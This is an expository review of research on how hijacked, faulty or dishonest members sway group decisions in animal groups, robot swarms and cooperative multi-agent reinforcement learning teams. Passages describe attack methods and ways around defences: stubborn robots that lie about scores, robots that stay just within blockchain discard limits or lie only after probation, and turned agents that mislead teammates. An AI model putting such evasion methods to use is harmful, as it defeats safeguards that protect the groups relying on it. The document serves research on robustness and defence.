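Suppose that 51 drones want to go to site A and 50 to site B, and an attacker switches one drone from A to B. If the sites are 115° apart as seen from the flock, the favoured course stays close to the average and turns by about 2°. If they are 125° apart, the favoured course swings from A to B, a turn of 125°. With camps this close in size, a single run will often go the other way by chance. In the 2005 simulations, six informed members usually beat five in a group of 100, so switching one of the six would also reverse the usual outcome.

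Both examples depend on the group being almost evenly divided to begin with. A swarm usually starts with one intended goal, in which case a lone altered agent has much less effect. If ten drones pull towards A and one pulls elsewhere, adding up the arrows shows that the one can turn the group by at most about 6°, even if it never stops pulling. That would still put the flock about ten metres off course after a hundred metres.

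The angle between two fixed sites also widens as a group approaches them. If the sites are 100 metres apart and the group heads for the midpoint, the angle is 90° when the group is 50 metres from the midpoint and reaches 120° only at 29 metres. A trial that ends before then shows a harmless compromise. Pinkoviezky and colleagues found that a long approach can help the majority, because the group drifts slightly towards the majority's goal while it is still averaging. When noise is low, this lead almost always decides the choice. A group that starts beyond the critical angle has no such lead, and the minority wins more often.

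Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, found the same switch in single animals. In their model, groups of brain cells compete much as the two camps do, and just before the switch the system becomes extremely sensitive to small differences between the options. They put flies and locusts in virtual reality with two identical black pillars. Most of the animals first headed between the pillars, then turned towards one when the angle between the two, as seen by the animal, reached about 110° for flies and 90° for locusts. About 30% went straight to a pillar.

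The critical angle varies with how quickly support between two goals turns into opposition as the angle θ between them grows. Sridhar and colleagues set the support that one goal gives another at cos(180° × (θ/180°)^ν), where a lower ν means that opposition begins at a smaller angle. With equal options and no noise, the critical angle is 120° for ν = 1 and 80° for ν = 0.5. An engineer would therefore have to measure the critical angle of a particular swarm instead of assuming 120°.

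### Replica fish in a shoal

Biologists have put artificial members into real groups. In *Quorum decision-making facilitates information transfer in fish shoals*, Ward, Sumpter and colleagues (2008) released sticklebacks into a Y-shaped maze with a refuge at the end of each arm. A motor towed one or more resin replica sticklebacks towards one of the refuges. The researchers tested groups of one, two, four and eight fish, ran each set-up 20 times, and recorded which way one randomly chosen fish went. Fish tested alone without a replica showed no preference for either side.

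One replica was enough to lead a single fish or a pair, but it had no statistically significant effect on groups of four or eight. Two replicas led both of these larger groups. Ward and colleagues explain this with a quorum response, in which a fish becomes much more likely to follow once enough others have gone. In each time step of their fitted model, an undecided fish goes a given way with probability

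*0.0078 + 0.4422 × F^3.2 ÷ (U^3.2 + F^3.2 + O^3.2)*

Here F is the number of fish and replicas that have recently gone that way, O is the number that have gone the other way, and U is the number still undecided. The exponent of 3.2 makes two leaders far more than twice as effective as one. The percentages below, calculated from this formula, are the chance that the first fish to move goes the same way as the replicas. A value of 50% means the replicas have no influence.

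| Fish in the group | One replica, model | One replica, experiment | Two replicas, model | Two replicas, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | Followed | – | Not tested |
| 2 | 87% | Followed | – | Not tested |
| 4 | 62% | No significant effect | 87% | Followed |
| 8 | 52% | No significant effect | 62% | Followed |

In a second set of trials, Ward and colleagues placed a replica perch, a predator, in one arm. Without a replica leader, only one of 20 single fish swam past the perch. When one replica leader went past it, single fish tended to follow, pairs showed no clear trend, and groups of four and eight mostly took the safe arm. When two or more replica leaders went past it, pairs followed 80% of the time and the larger groups 30–40% of the time.

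Ignoring a lone leader protects a shoal well against accidental mistakes. If one fish in 20 goes the wrong way by accident, and the fish err independently, two fish chosen in advance will both go the wrong way only once in 400 trials. The two replicas went the same way because the experimenters had put them on the same line. An attacker who controls two robots can coordinate them just as easily, so a quorum of two gives much less protection against hijacking than against accidents.

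*Parasite-infected sticklebacks increase the risk-taking behaviour of uninfected group members* describes a natural case of altered members, in which a tapeworm changes how infected sticklebacks respond to danger. After a simulated bird attack, the healthy fish changed their response when infected fish outnumbered them. The fitted curve was about as steep as the one for the replicas.

### Robots that preferred the lighter shelter

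The replicas moved along a fixed line regardless of what the live fish did. *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices* (Halloy, Sempo and colleagues, 2007) describes small robots that also responded to the animals. Cockroaches like to rest in the dark and stay longer where others are resting, so a group usually gathers under one shelter. The robots followed the same rules and carried filter paper with cockroach scent on it. Each trial lasted three hours in a round arena one metre across, with two shelters that could each hold the whole group.

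Halloy and colleagues first checked that the robots fitted in with the cockroaches. They offered two identical dark shelters to mixed groups of 12 cockroaches and four robots with a normal preference for the dark. The groups made a clear choice in 28 of 30 trials, and their choices followed the same pattern as those of 16 cockroaches without robots.

The researchers then made one shelter lighter and reversed the robots' preference. Groups of 16 cockroaches chose a shelter in 22 of 30 trials, and 27% of those choices were for the lighter one. When four robots replaced four of the cockroaches, the figure rose to 61%. The mixed groups chose the dark shelter in the other 39%, and whichever shelter they chose, the robots and cockroaches ended up under it together.

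The robots changed many outcomes even though they sometimes gave in. Because they stayed near the cockroaches, they could still influence the choice, much like a drone with a moderate ω. But the robots made up a quarter of the group, so the experiment doesn't show what one robot could do. Replacing four cockroaches also removed four animals that preferred the dark, which may account for part of the shift. Testing a group with four dark-preferring robots and the same unequal shelters would separate the two effects, as the switched-off robot did for the blocked corridor.

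### Members with no destination of their own

Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011), in *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, found that members without a goal can stop a determined minority from controlling a group. In their simulations, six members with ω = 0.3 preferred one target, and five preferred another more strongly, with a higher ω. Without uninformed members, the five controlled the group's direction once their ω was high enough, at 0.4 for example. Adding uninformed members returned control to the six. An uninformed member has no preferred target and tends to go along with most of its neighbours, so it amplifies a small advantage in numbers. The effect was strongest at a certain number of uninformed members and slowly faded beyond it as random noise took over.

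The researchers tested this with golden shiners, a schooling fish with a natural preference for yellow. They trained six fish to swim to a blue target and five to swim to a yellow one, then ran 18 trials each with zero, five and ten untrained fish added. The yellow minority prevailed when there were no untrained fish, but the blue majority won more often as untrained fish were added. When the majority was trained to yellow instead, it won 72% of the trials, and untrained fish made no significant difference. The species' preference for yellow makes the main result more convincing, because any bias in the untrained fish should have favoured the minority.

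This protection limits the extra influence a minority gets from being determined, whether the minority is right or wrong. If the five fish had known that the blue target was dangerous, the untrained fish would have made it harder for them to lead the group away, just as filtering let the other robots outvote the one that had seen the closed wing.

Later work also casts doubt on adding uninformed members as a defence against a minority. Pinkoviezky and colleagues simulated six members against five with equally strong preferences, and found that more uninformed members made the group decide faster but could let the minority win more often. As the group starts to move one way, the winning camp gathers at the front and the losing camp at the back. Uninformed members increase the distance between the two, so a minority that gets ahead by chance is harder to overrule. In the shiner experiment,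 the minority had the stronger preference, so uninformed members may help the majority in that case but harm it when both sides' preferences are equally strong.

The effect of uninformed members also depends on there being only two destinations. When Sridhar and colleagues simulated a group with three targets, uninformed members almost always led it to the middle one, because they averaged the influences on them. The group could choose freely among the three only if members gradually lost interest in a goal while the group moved elsewhere. The 2005 model already had a similar optional rule, under which a full-strength preference fades to nothing after 100 seconds of travel in the wrong direction. Such a rule may suit an animal that benefits from staying with its group, but a hijacked drone can keep its preference at full strength while the others' preferences fade.

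## Robot swarms with a dishonest robot

Robots cannot see what a neighbour's sensors detect, so an altered robot can move exactly as the others do and lie about what it has found. Researchers often study this with a task in which robots wander over a floor of black and white tiles and must agree which colour is more common. No robot sees the whole floor, so each relies partly on what the others report.

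### How the robots vote

Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018), in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, simulated 20 robots in a square arena two metres across. In their tests with dishonest robots, 66% of the 400 tiles were white. Each robot holds an opinion, black or white, and half of the robots start with each. They repeat a procedure that Gabriele Valentini and colleagues had developed:

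1. Explore. The robot wanders for about ten seconds, reading the colour beneath it ten times a second. Its score is the share of readings that match its opinion, so a robot that holds white scores about 0.66 and one that holds black about 0.34.
2. Broadcast. The robot keeps wandering and sends its opinion to any robot within 50 centimetres. It does this for a time proportional to its score, on average 6.6 seconds for white and 3.4 seconds for black.
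3. Update. In the last three seconds of broadcasting, the robot also listens. It uses the last two opinions it received to decide whether to change its own, then goes back to exploring.

Under the copying rule, the robot adopts one of the two opinions at random. Under the majority rule, it counts its own opinion along with the two and sides with the majority. A third rule, comparison, has robots send their scores too, and a robot adopts a neighbour's opinion only if the neighbour's score is higher than its own. (Under comparison, the broadcasting time does not depend on the score.)

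Whether robots decide by copying or by majority, white tends to win because its supporters broadcast for longer, so the other robots hear white more often. The procedure works only if robots calculate their scores honestly.

### One robot that always reports black

The dishonest robots in this study are stubborn agents. They always broadcast black and claim a score of 1.0, whatever they have seen, but otherwise follow the procedure. The false score makes each one broadcast for ten seconds on average, about three times as long as an honest robot that holds black, so they also send more than their share of the messages.

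By a rough calculation for the copying rule, which assumes that the robots mix well, each dishonest robot keeps about two honest ones on black at any moment. In a swarm of 20, one dishonest robot would leave about 17 of the 19 honest robots on white, while seven would keep all 13 honest robots on black.

These figures are averages. In any finite group with a zealot, here the dishonest robot, opinions can keep changing until everyone agrees with the zealot. Strobel and colleagues found that unprotected swarms with dishonest members always settled on black if the simulation ran long enough.

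To make the results comparable, the researchers stopped each run as soon as the honest robots first agreed on either colour. Even by this lenient measure, a few dishonest robots were enough to make swarms that used copying or majority choose white less than half the time. In swarms that used comparison, three to five dishonest robots converted some but not all of the honest robots, and the swarm took a very long time to agree on a colour.

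### Slower, stuck or wrong

A dishonest robot can do damage without favouring one answer. In *Keep calm and vote on* (2019), Canciani, Talamali and colleagues simulated 100 robots choosing the best of several sites. A decision counted once 80 robots agreed. They designed one kind of malicious robot for each kind of damage.

A contrarian backs whichever option is less popular in the messages it receives, which slows agreement. A robot that changes its opinion at every step adds noise, which can stop the swarm from reaching 80. If the swarm has a deadline, slow agreement and no agreement both mean failure. Stubborn robots that all back the same inferior site can make the swarm choose it.

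In one test with four sites, the inferior sites were only 40% as good as the best. Under most of the voting rules, five coordinated stubborn robots among the 100 still made the swarm choose an inferior site. Rules based on the majority resisted the attack best. The five had disproportionate influence because they broadcast at every step, while honest robots broadcast in proportion to site quality. Canciani and colleagues also ran 20 preliminary trials with 50 small physical robots. The results agreed with the simulations, but the only attackers were contrarians.

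### Becoming undecided before changing sides

Cross-inhibition is a voting rule based on how honeybees choose a nest. A robot that holds the opinion "white" and hears "black" becomes undecided and stops broadcasting, then adopts the next opinion it hears.

This extra step favours the majority. Suppose 80 of 100 robots hold white, 20 hold black, and all broadcast equally. If each robot copies one message, about 16 robots change from white to black and 16 from black to white, so neither side gains. Under cross-inhibition, about 16 robots from each side become undecided instead. At least four-fifths of the messages these 32 robots hear next are white, so most of them join the white side.

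Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, compared the two rules when some updates are driven by a stubborn robot, a corrupted message or a robot's own quick reading of the floor, rather than by ordinary neighbours. Their model treats these three disturbances as mathematically equivalent. With two options of nearly equal quality, copying robots split evenly when disturbances drove 5% of updates and three-quarters of those disturbances favoured the worse option. One dishonest robot in 20 would have about this much influence, and it would favour the worse option every time.

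Cross-inhibition still produced a clear majority when disturbances caused 17% of updates, or 40% in a version where disturbances only make a robot undecided. But the majority sometimes favoured the worse option, because near-unanimity on either option is stable. Larger swarms made this mistake less often. A swarm that would have failed to decide by copying can therefore make the wrong decision with cross-inhibition, which is an improvement only where a delay would do more harm than a mistake.

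Zakir and colleagues also ran 24 trials with 50 physical robots, and the results closely matched the model. The disturbance in those trials was the robots' noisy sensing, so the evidence about stubborn robots comes from the model. They caution that the equivalence between disturbances may not hold in small swarms or when robots meet only some of the others.

### The same false report without an attacker

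A faulty robot can send the same message as a dishonest one without any change to its objective. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), had their dishonest robots report that the floor had no white tiles. They based this on faults that can occur in real robots. For example, a robot stuck on a black tile with its wheels spinning keeps detecting black and reports it.

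A partly broken robot can do more harm to a swarm than one that has failed completely. Alan Winfield and Julien Nembrini made this point in 2006, as Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020) recount in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*. Winfield and Nembrini studied swarms whose members stay together by turning back when they lose radio contact. A robot that loses all power drops out of contact, and the others move on without it. A robot that loses only its motors keeps signalling, so the others still treat it as a member, and it can hold the whole swarm in place.

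The anchored swarm shows that a robot can disrupt the group without having a hostile goal. The broken robot still has the same objective as the others and follows the same rules as far as it can, so an investigator would find nothing wrong with its messages.

### Recording votes in a shared ledger

The best-studied protection for the tile task is a blockchain, a shared ledger that every robot keeps a copy of. Each robot signs its messages with its own secret key, so no robot can vote in another's name. When two robots meet, they exchange records and settle on one version of the ledger. Each block of records includes a code calculated from the previous block, so a robot that altered an old record would have to redo every block after it. The ledger also contains a smart contract, a small program that all the robots run on the same records.

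In the 2018 experiments, a robot that has finished broadcasting gets its next opinion from this program, which picks two opinions from the ledger, applies the voting rule and records the result. If the robot then votes for a different colour, the program blacklists it and ignores all its later votes. A robot that always votes black goes undetected until the first time the program assigns it white.

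Under the copying and majority rules, swarms protected by the blacklist chose white more than half the time for almost every number of dishonest robots up to nine of the 20. The blacklist never caught an honest robot. Under the comparison rule, however, it gave little protection. A robot that claims a score of 1.0 never encounters a higher score, so the rule always lets it keep black and its votes never contradict the record.

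The program thus checks whether robots obey the voting rule, but not whether they tell the truth. Even under copying, a cleverer robot could accept every colour it was given but vote as often as possible when that colour was black and rarely when it was white. No other robot could check the scores behind those votes.

### Paying a deposit to send a report

The later experiments changed the question from which colour is more common to what share of the tiles is white. The robots now sent estimates, and the program could compare them. In the 2023 version, the protection worked as follows:

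1. Every robot receives 20 tokens when the ledger reaches its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th block and so on, so free tokens become steadily rarer.
2. A robot must deposit 40 tokens to send an estimate.
3. Once the program has as many estimates as there are robots, it averages them. From the second round on, it first discards any estimate too far from the current average.
4. Robots whose estimates it accepts get their deposits back, plus an equal share of the deposits that the others lost.

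In an example from Strobel and colleagues, three of 16 robots send estimates that the program discards. Those three lose 120 tokens between them, and each of the other 13 gains about nine. A robot that keeps sending false estimates soon has too few tokens to send more.

The 2020 experiments used an earlier form of this scheme with 20 simulated robots on a floor that was 75% white. The dishonest robots always reported 0%. When the robots averaged their estimates, one dishonest robot increased the honest robots' error by a median of more than ten percentage points. The honest robots' estimates stayed above 0% because each robot mixed its own fresh reading into the average every 45 seconds. Discarding extreme values worked with up to three dishonest robots, but not with more. The ledger's error changed little with up to seven dishonest robots in runs of fixed length. With seven dishonest robots,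 however, it averaged about 20 percentage points in runs where the swarm itself decided whether it had reached agreement.

In 2023, Strobel and colleagues had 24 physical robots estimate how much of a floor was white, when the true share was 25%. With no dishonest robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points, about the same as for a plain average. With nine dishonest robots reporting 0%, the median error stayed below 2.2 points, whereas a plain average of all 24 reports would be off by about nine. Agreement took longer as the number of dishonest robots grew, because fewer estimates counted towards the result. Each setting had only five physical runs, but 20 simulated runs of each gave similar results. In further simulations with a quarter of the robots dishonest, the median error stayed below three points in swarms of up to 120, and agreement took less than twice as long with 120 robots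 as with eight.

The outcome depends heavily on how far an estimate may differ from the average before the program discards it. The 2023 paper gives this limit as 20 percentage points, but Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, describe it as 10. The smaller figure fits the results better. If each of the 24 robots sends one estimate, with nine reporting 0% and the honest ones about 25%, the first average is about 16%. A limit of 20 points would accept the false reports, whereas a limit of 10 would exclude them and only just accept the honest ones. With a few more dishonest robots at the start, the program would begin to discard honest estimates as well.

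### Costs, forged names and honest losers

Running the ledger takes computing power, storage and time. On small physical robots, it increased average processor use from about 5% to 31%. After ten hours with 120 simulated robots, each copy of the ledger took up about 74 megabytes, which is little for a modern memory card. Delay is harder to avoid. Blocks in the 2023 system were at least 15 seconds apart, and the 2018 system waited for six blocks, about 100 seconds, before it relied on a record. A swarm can use such a ledger to agree on a map, but it is too slow for avoiding collisions.

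Deposits make it harder for one robot to pose as many. In the 2020 simulations, a single robot that invented a new name every second defeated both averaging and the discarding of extreme values. Under the ledger, a new name starts with no tokens, so the robot cannot send anything under it. This protection depends on how robots get tokens. In the 2020 system, they earned them by solving computing puzzles, which would favour an attacker with a faster computer. The 2023 system gave free tokens to every registered robot, so it needed a fixed list of members to stop a robot from registering twice. Attackers could rewrite the ledger if they controlled most of the computing power in the 2020 system or most of the robots in the 2023 system.

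Honest robots can also lose their deposits. In one simulated run with 24 robots, two honest ones lost theirs after sending poor estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor. They earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots over the next ten hours. The problem is worse when the black tiles are unevenly spread. When Strobel and colleagues put them all on one side of the floor, honest robots got very different readings depending on where they had been. In that setup, plain averaging was more accurate than either form of protection when there were no dishonest robots.

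Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues, in *A Generic Framework for Byzantine-tolerant Consensus Achievement in Robot Swarms*, suggest that token balances can help distinguish faulty robots from malicious ones. A malicious robot that always lies loses most of its tokens, while a faulty robot that is sometimes right keeps more of them. Token balances would therefore distinguish a liar from a robot with a slightly dirty sensor, but not from one stuck on a black tile, which sends the same report every time. A liar that told the truth often enough could also be mistaken for a faulty robot.

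### The one-third limit

The one-third limit on Byzantine members comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. In the problem, generals must agree on a plan by messenger even though some of the generals are traitors.

An example with three robots shows why honest robots cannot be sure of agreeing when one in three is dishonest. Robot A tells B and C which colour to adopt, and B and C then compare what they heard. Suppose B heard "white" from A, but C says that A told it "black". Either A told them different things or C is lying, and B cannot tell which. If C is the liar, B must adopt white, because honest robots have to follow an honest A. B has the same information if A is the liar, so it must adopt white in that case too. But when A is the liar, C adopts black by the same reasoning, so the two honest robots disagree.

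The result assumes that every robot can reach every other, that messages arrive unaltered, and that the receiver knows who sent each message and notices if one is missing. It also assumes that a robot cannot prove to a third robot what it heard, but signatures make this possible. With them, C can no longer invent a message from A, and if A signs two different orders, B and C can show them to each other. If signed messages arrive on time, honest robots can agree on what A said no matter how many of the others are dishonest.

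Messages between wandering robots often do not arrive on time, and the one-third limit then applies again even if the messages are signed. *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains why for a swarm that votes on what it has observed. Suppose that four of 12 robots are attackers. The swarm cannot require more than eight votes, because the attackers might never vote, and the other robots could not tell whether they were hostile or out of range. If the swarm required only six votes, the attackers could cast four of them, a majority. If it requires eight, they can cast only half. But if one of the four honest voters mistakenly votes the same way as the attackers, the attackers win by five to three.

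Pacheco and colleagues tested this limit with 12 physical robots that had to agree on the colour of a landmark. With up to four attackers, no false proposal succeeded. They then ran 400 longer simulations with four attackers, in which each robot's vote was weighted by the number of tokens it held. In five of these, accidental faults helped the attackers take over and end with more than 60% of the tokens.

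A physical swarm can do better than the limit suggests if its dishonest robots do less harm than they could. In the 2023 experiments, nine of the 24 robots (37.5%) were dishonest, and the swarm still found nearly the right answer. The dishonest robots sent every robot the same false value and did not tamper with the ledger, whereas the theorem has to cover robots that choose the most damaging message for each listener.

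It can also do worse, because robots can physically block each other's view. In the landmark experiments, three or four attackers could stand side by side and hide the landmark from the others. This delayed agreement about as much as the most effective attack using false reports and missing votes, and the attackers lost their tokens more slowly. Counting messages more carefully does not help a robot that cannot get a clear view. The theorem also guarantees only that honest members agree, and they may still agree on the wrong colour if their sensors are faulty.

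### Deciding which robots may join

All these experiments had a fixed list of members. If robots from different owners can come and go, an attacker can keep sending new ones. Zakir and colleagues first tested the 2023 protection in such an open swarm. Every two minutes, a new dishonest robot joined a swarm that began with eight honest robots. Robots that always reported 0% did not stop the swarm from reaching the right answer. Robots that reported nine points below the current average stayed just within the limit. Each accepted report lowered the average, which allowed the next report to be lower, and the average gradually moved towards zero. The 2023 paper had described the effect of this kind of attack as probably limited.

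The new system lets the robots vote on whom to remove. Each robot with a vote lists the members it suspects, using its own secret method. The program removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. Honest robots look mainly for three or more members with nearly identical reports, while dishonest ones name honest robots. Newcomers cannot vote until they have contributed a set number of valid estimates. New robots can also enter whenever the swarm removes one, which limits how fast an attacker can add members.

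In the hardest test, two dishonest robots joined a swarm of 12 honest ones after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more joined each time the swarm removed a robot. With a probation of ten estimates, the share of dishonest robots rose as high as 80%, but the honest robots could still remove newcomers because many of them could not yet vote. No robots joined in the last 15 minutes, and the dishonest share fell below a third. With a probation of one estimate, the newcomers could vote almost at once, and they removed honest robots until the dishonest share reached 100%.

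Detection was fairly easy in this test because every newcomer was dishonest and the swarm could identify them by their similar reports. When each newcomer had an even chance of being honest, the swarm also removed many honest robots, partly because honest reports become more alike as a swarm approaches agreement. Trials with eight physical robots, run once for each setting, showed a similar pattern. All the dishonest robots lied from the moment they joined, but an attacker could have its robots report truthfully for ten estimates and start lying once they had a vote.

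## Game-playing teams in which one trained agent is turned

The robots in the tile task followed rules that engineers had written. Many newer teams learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn more of a numerical reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together and share one reward. Nobody tells them how to divide the work, so each agent must learn which of its actions help, given what the others tend to do.

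Much of the research on turned teammates uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier, sees only what is nearby, and decides at each step whether to move, stop or attack a particular enemy. A scripted computer player controls the other side. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward at each step as

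*team reward = damage dealt to enemies + 10 for each enemy killed + 200 for winning*

The agents learn to maximise the total reward over a battle, with later rewards counting slightly less. The scores below are rescaled so that a win is worth about 20.

During training, a central program uses information about the whole battlefield to help work out how much each agent contributed. In a method called QMIX, each agent estimates the value of each of its possible actions, and a central network combines these estimates into one for the team. In another method, MAPPO, a central critic evaluates the agents' actions, and the agents adjust their behaviour accordingly. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

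### Learning to rely on a teammate

Agents trained on a shared reward learn to fit in with what their teammates usually do. Suppose four soldiers face four enemies, and each enemy falls after four hits. If the soldiers all shoot at the same enemy, one enemy falls per round, and the enemies fire 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 shots in total. If each soldier picks a different enemy, all four enemies last until the fourth round and fire 16 shots. Soldiers therefore learn to shoot where their teammates are shooting, which works well as long as the teammates choose sensible targets.

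A simpler game shows how much such a habit can lower a team's score. Two players choose A or B at the same time in each of 100 rounds. In some rounds they earn a point for making the same choice, and in others for making different ones. They are always told which kind of round it is. Players that train together can settle on a convention that determines what each will choose, and earn 100 points. If one player then turns against the team, it can predict the other's choice exactly and make every round fail, so the score falls to 0.

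A player that chose at random would earn about 50 points with a hostile partner, because the partner could not predict its choices, but it would also earn only about 50 with a loyal one. The convention is the better strategy if fewer than half of all partners are hostile. In ordinary training none are, so the team has no reason to learn anything else.

### The first attack through a single agent

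*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to show that an attacker can control a team's reward through one agent. The researchers used QMIX to train a team of two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. The team faced a computer-controlled team with the same make-up. When the researchers attacked one Stalker and left the other four agents unchanged, the trained team's win rate fell from about 99% to 0% and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4.

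In the first stage of the attack, a separate program learned which actions by the Stalker would reduce the team's reward most. In the second, the attacker slightly changed the information the Stalker received, so that the Stalker's own network chose those actions. This is closer to giving an agent a false belief than to altering its objective, because the trained network stayed the same. Even so, the false information reduced the team's reward by 10.62 points, almost as much as the 10.65 points lost when the researchers controlled the Stalker directly.

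Lin and colleagues also controlled the Stalker in less sophisticated ways, playing 500 battles with each:

| What the Stalker did | Average team reward | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Played normally | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Acted at random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Took the action it rated worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Followed a learned hostile policy | 9.39 | 0% |

Random actions alone caused about 84% of the fall in reward. They serve as a control, like the switched-off robot in the corridor, and the result suggests that the team lost mainly because it was missing a useful member. The hostile objective made the defeat only somewhat worse. The team's reward includes any damage the Stalker would have done, so these figures overstate the Stalker's effect on the other four.

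Under the hostile policy, the Stalker left its team at the start, hid until the others were almost defeated, and then walked towards the enemy and died. At times it lured some of its teammates away. When it simply took the action it rated worst, it walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed there, even after its team had lost.

### Why one team fled and one traitor hid

Different alterations can produce quite different group behaviour. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared several. One reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each battle during training, so that a reward of 5 became a penalty of 5. Since all the agents share one reward, this changed the whole team's objective. Another changed only one agent, after the team had been trained, by giving it a new policy that was rewarded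 when its teammates suffered damage, died or lost the battle.

The results for 11 soldiers against 11, averaged over 32 battles, were:

| Alteration | Training method | Battles won | Own soldiers lost | Enemies killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | QMIX | 100% | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| None | MAPPO | 100% | 2.8 | 11.0 |
| Largest rewards reversed | QMIX | 0% | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Largest rewards reversed | MAPPO | 0% | 11.0 | 0.2 |
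| One hostile member | QMIX | 6% | 10.7 | 4.8 |
| One hostile member | MAPPO | 0% | 11.0 | 6.3 |

The agents on the team with reversed rewards fled rather than losing on purpose, and many battles ended when time ran out with soldiers alive on both sides. The reward formula explains much of this. Its largest rewards are for killing enemies and winning, so reversing it turns the 200 points for a win into a penalty of 200. A team that runs away earns 0, which is now much better than winning. The formula does not include the team's own losses, so reversing it does not reward dying.

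Guo and colleagues give two reasons why the agents also tried to stay alive. The first is that a death lowers the reward, and a low reward keeps its original sign. The second is that a dead agent cannot earn any more reward. The results fit the second reason better, because some teams lost between two and four soldiers, killed nobody and still scored exactly 0. Fleeing did not always keep the agents alive. The MAPPO team in the table lost all its soldiers in every battle.

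The single hostile agent's reward included its teammates' losses, so it had a reason to make the team lose. It hid behind its teammates while they attacked as usual, and its behaviour affected their decisions in ways that led to their defeat. After they all died, it moved forward and was quickly killed, which completed the loss.

Guo and colleagues point out that teams of ten trained soldiers normally beat 11 enemies almost every time. Here ten loyal soldiers and a traitor almost always lost to 11 enemies. This suggests that a traitor does more harm than a missing soldier, though training could also explain the difference, because the loyal soldiers had learned to rely on an eleventh member and the normal teams had learned to fight as ten. A fairer test would remove one soldier from the team of 11.

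### Steering the majority

A hostile agent may do more damage by changing what its teammates do than by withdrawing its own help. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that works by influencing teammates. The attacker controls one agent, cannot alter what the others see, and does not know how their networks work. During training, the attacker is rewarded for harming the team and also for pushing each teammate towards a target action. A second learning program chooses the targets so that together they produce the worst result for the team.

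Researchers commonly measure influence between two agents by how well each one's actions predict the other's. A hostile agent can raise this figure by adapting to its teammates, without changing anything they do. Li and colleagues therefore counted only the attacker's influence on the others. When they used the two-way measure instead, the attack often worked less well than with no reward for influence.

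The new attack outperformed four earlier ones in ten of 12 simulated tasks. Six were StarCraft battles, and in the other six, separate agents controlled the joints of a simulated moving body. In a battle of ten soldiers against 11, the hostile soldier's movements split its team into two groups, and the first to arrive faced the enemy's full strength alone. The soldiers also spread their fire over several enemies instead of concentrating it. Each of the other soldiers still had its original objective and trained network, but the habits that normally coordinated the team now worked against it.

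Li and colleagues then tested the attack on ten small physical robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. One robot was hostile and scored more the farther apart all the robots were. The researchers ran ten physical trials of each method. With the four earlier attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the other nine gathered without it. A drone that pursues its own goal very strongly similarly loses influence by leaving the flock. With the new attack, one of the nine joined the hostile robot. The new attack scored an average of 5.43 points more than the best earlier method, a statistically significant difference.

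In the physical trials, one robot lured away one other, while the remaining eight still gathered. The evidence that a single agent can mislead most of its team comes from the simulations.

### Which findings still hold

These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used one game. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, small drones, traffic lights and power grids. They disturbed the agents' observations, actions or environment in 13 ways, and measured the team's robustness (how well it performs while the disturbance continues) and resilience (how well it performs afterwards, starting from the situation the disturbance left behind). If an agent were turned, resilience would correspond to how well the team recovers once someone has repaired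 that agent.

Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best were also the most robust and resilient. This link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. A high score in ordinary tests is therefore some evidence that a team can cope with a slightly unreliable member, but much weaker evidence that it can cope with a hostile one.

The study also found that a team's robustness to small disturbances of every agent poorly predicts its robustness to a larger disturbance of one agent. Li and colleagues call the two uncorrelated, but their statistical test shows only that they are less correlated than robustness to disturbances with the same scope. Even so, a developer who adds a little noise to every agent cannot assume that the team will withstand one turned member.

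Vulnerability depended partly on the training method. MADDPG, which adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and the related HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. This agrees with the earlier StarCraft results from Guo and colleagues. When they slightly altered what the agents saw in the battle with Stalkers and Zealots, the MAPPO team still won 66% of its battles and the QMIX team only 9%. With a hostile member on the team, neither won any.

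The 2025 study did not include QMIX, and its disturbances of a single agent were much milder than a takeover. The disturbing policy had a weight of only 20% in that agent's actions, so the agent still behaved mostly as usual.

Lee and colleagues filled the first gap in 2026 by testing several QMIX teams in StarCraft, including some trained to withstand attacks. Most did much worse when the researchers disabled one randomly chosen soldier. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. The brittleness Lin and colleagues found in QMIX teams therefore persists, even in some versions designed to be robust.

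Lee and colleagues also developed a training method that reduces it. At the start of each practice battle, the method randomly divides the team into two groups and hides each group from the other. It also sometimes replaces the smaller group's actions with ones that are as unrelated as possible to what the larger group is doing. With one soldier disabled, teams trained this way won 88.4% of battles that began as eight against eight, and 88.7% of battles between mixed teams of ten.

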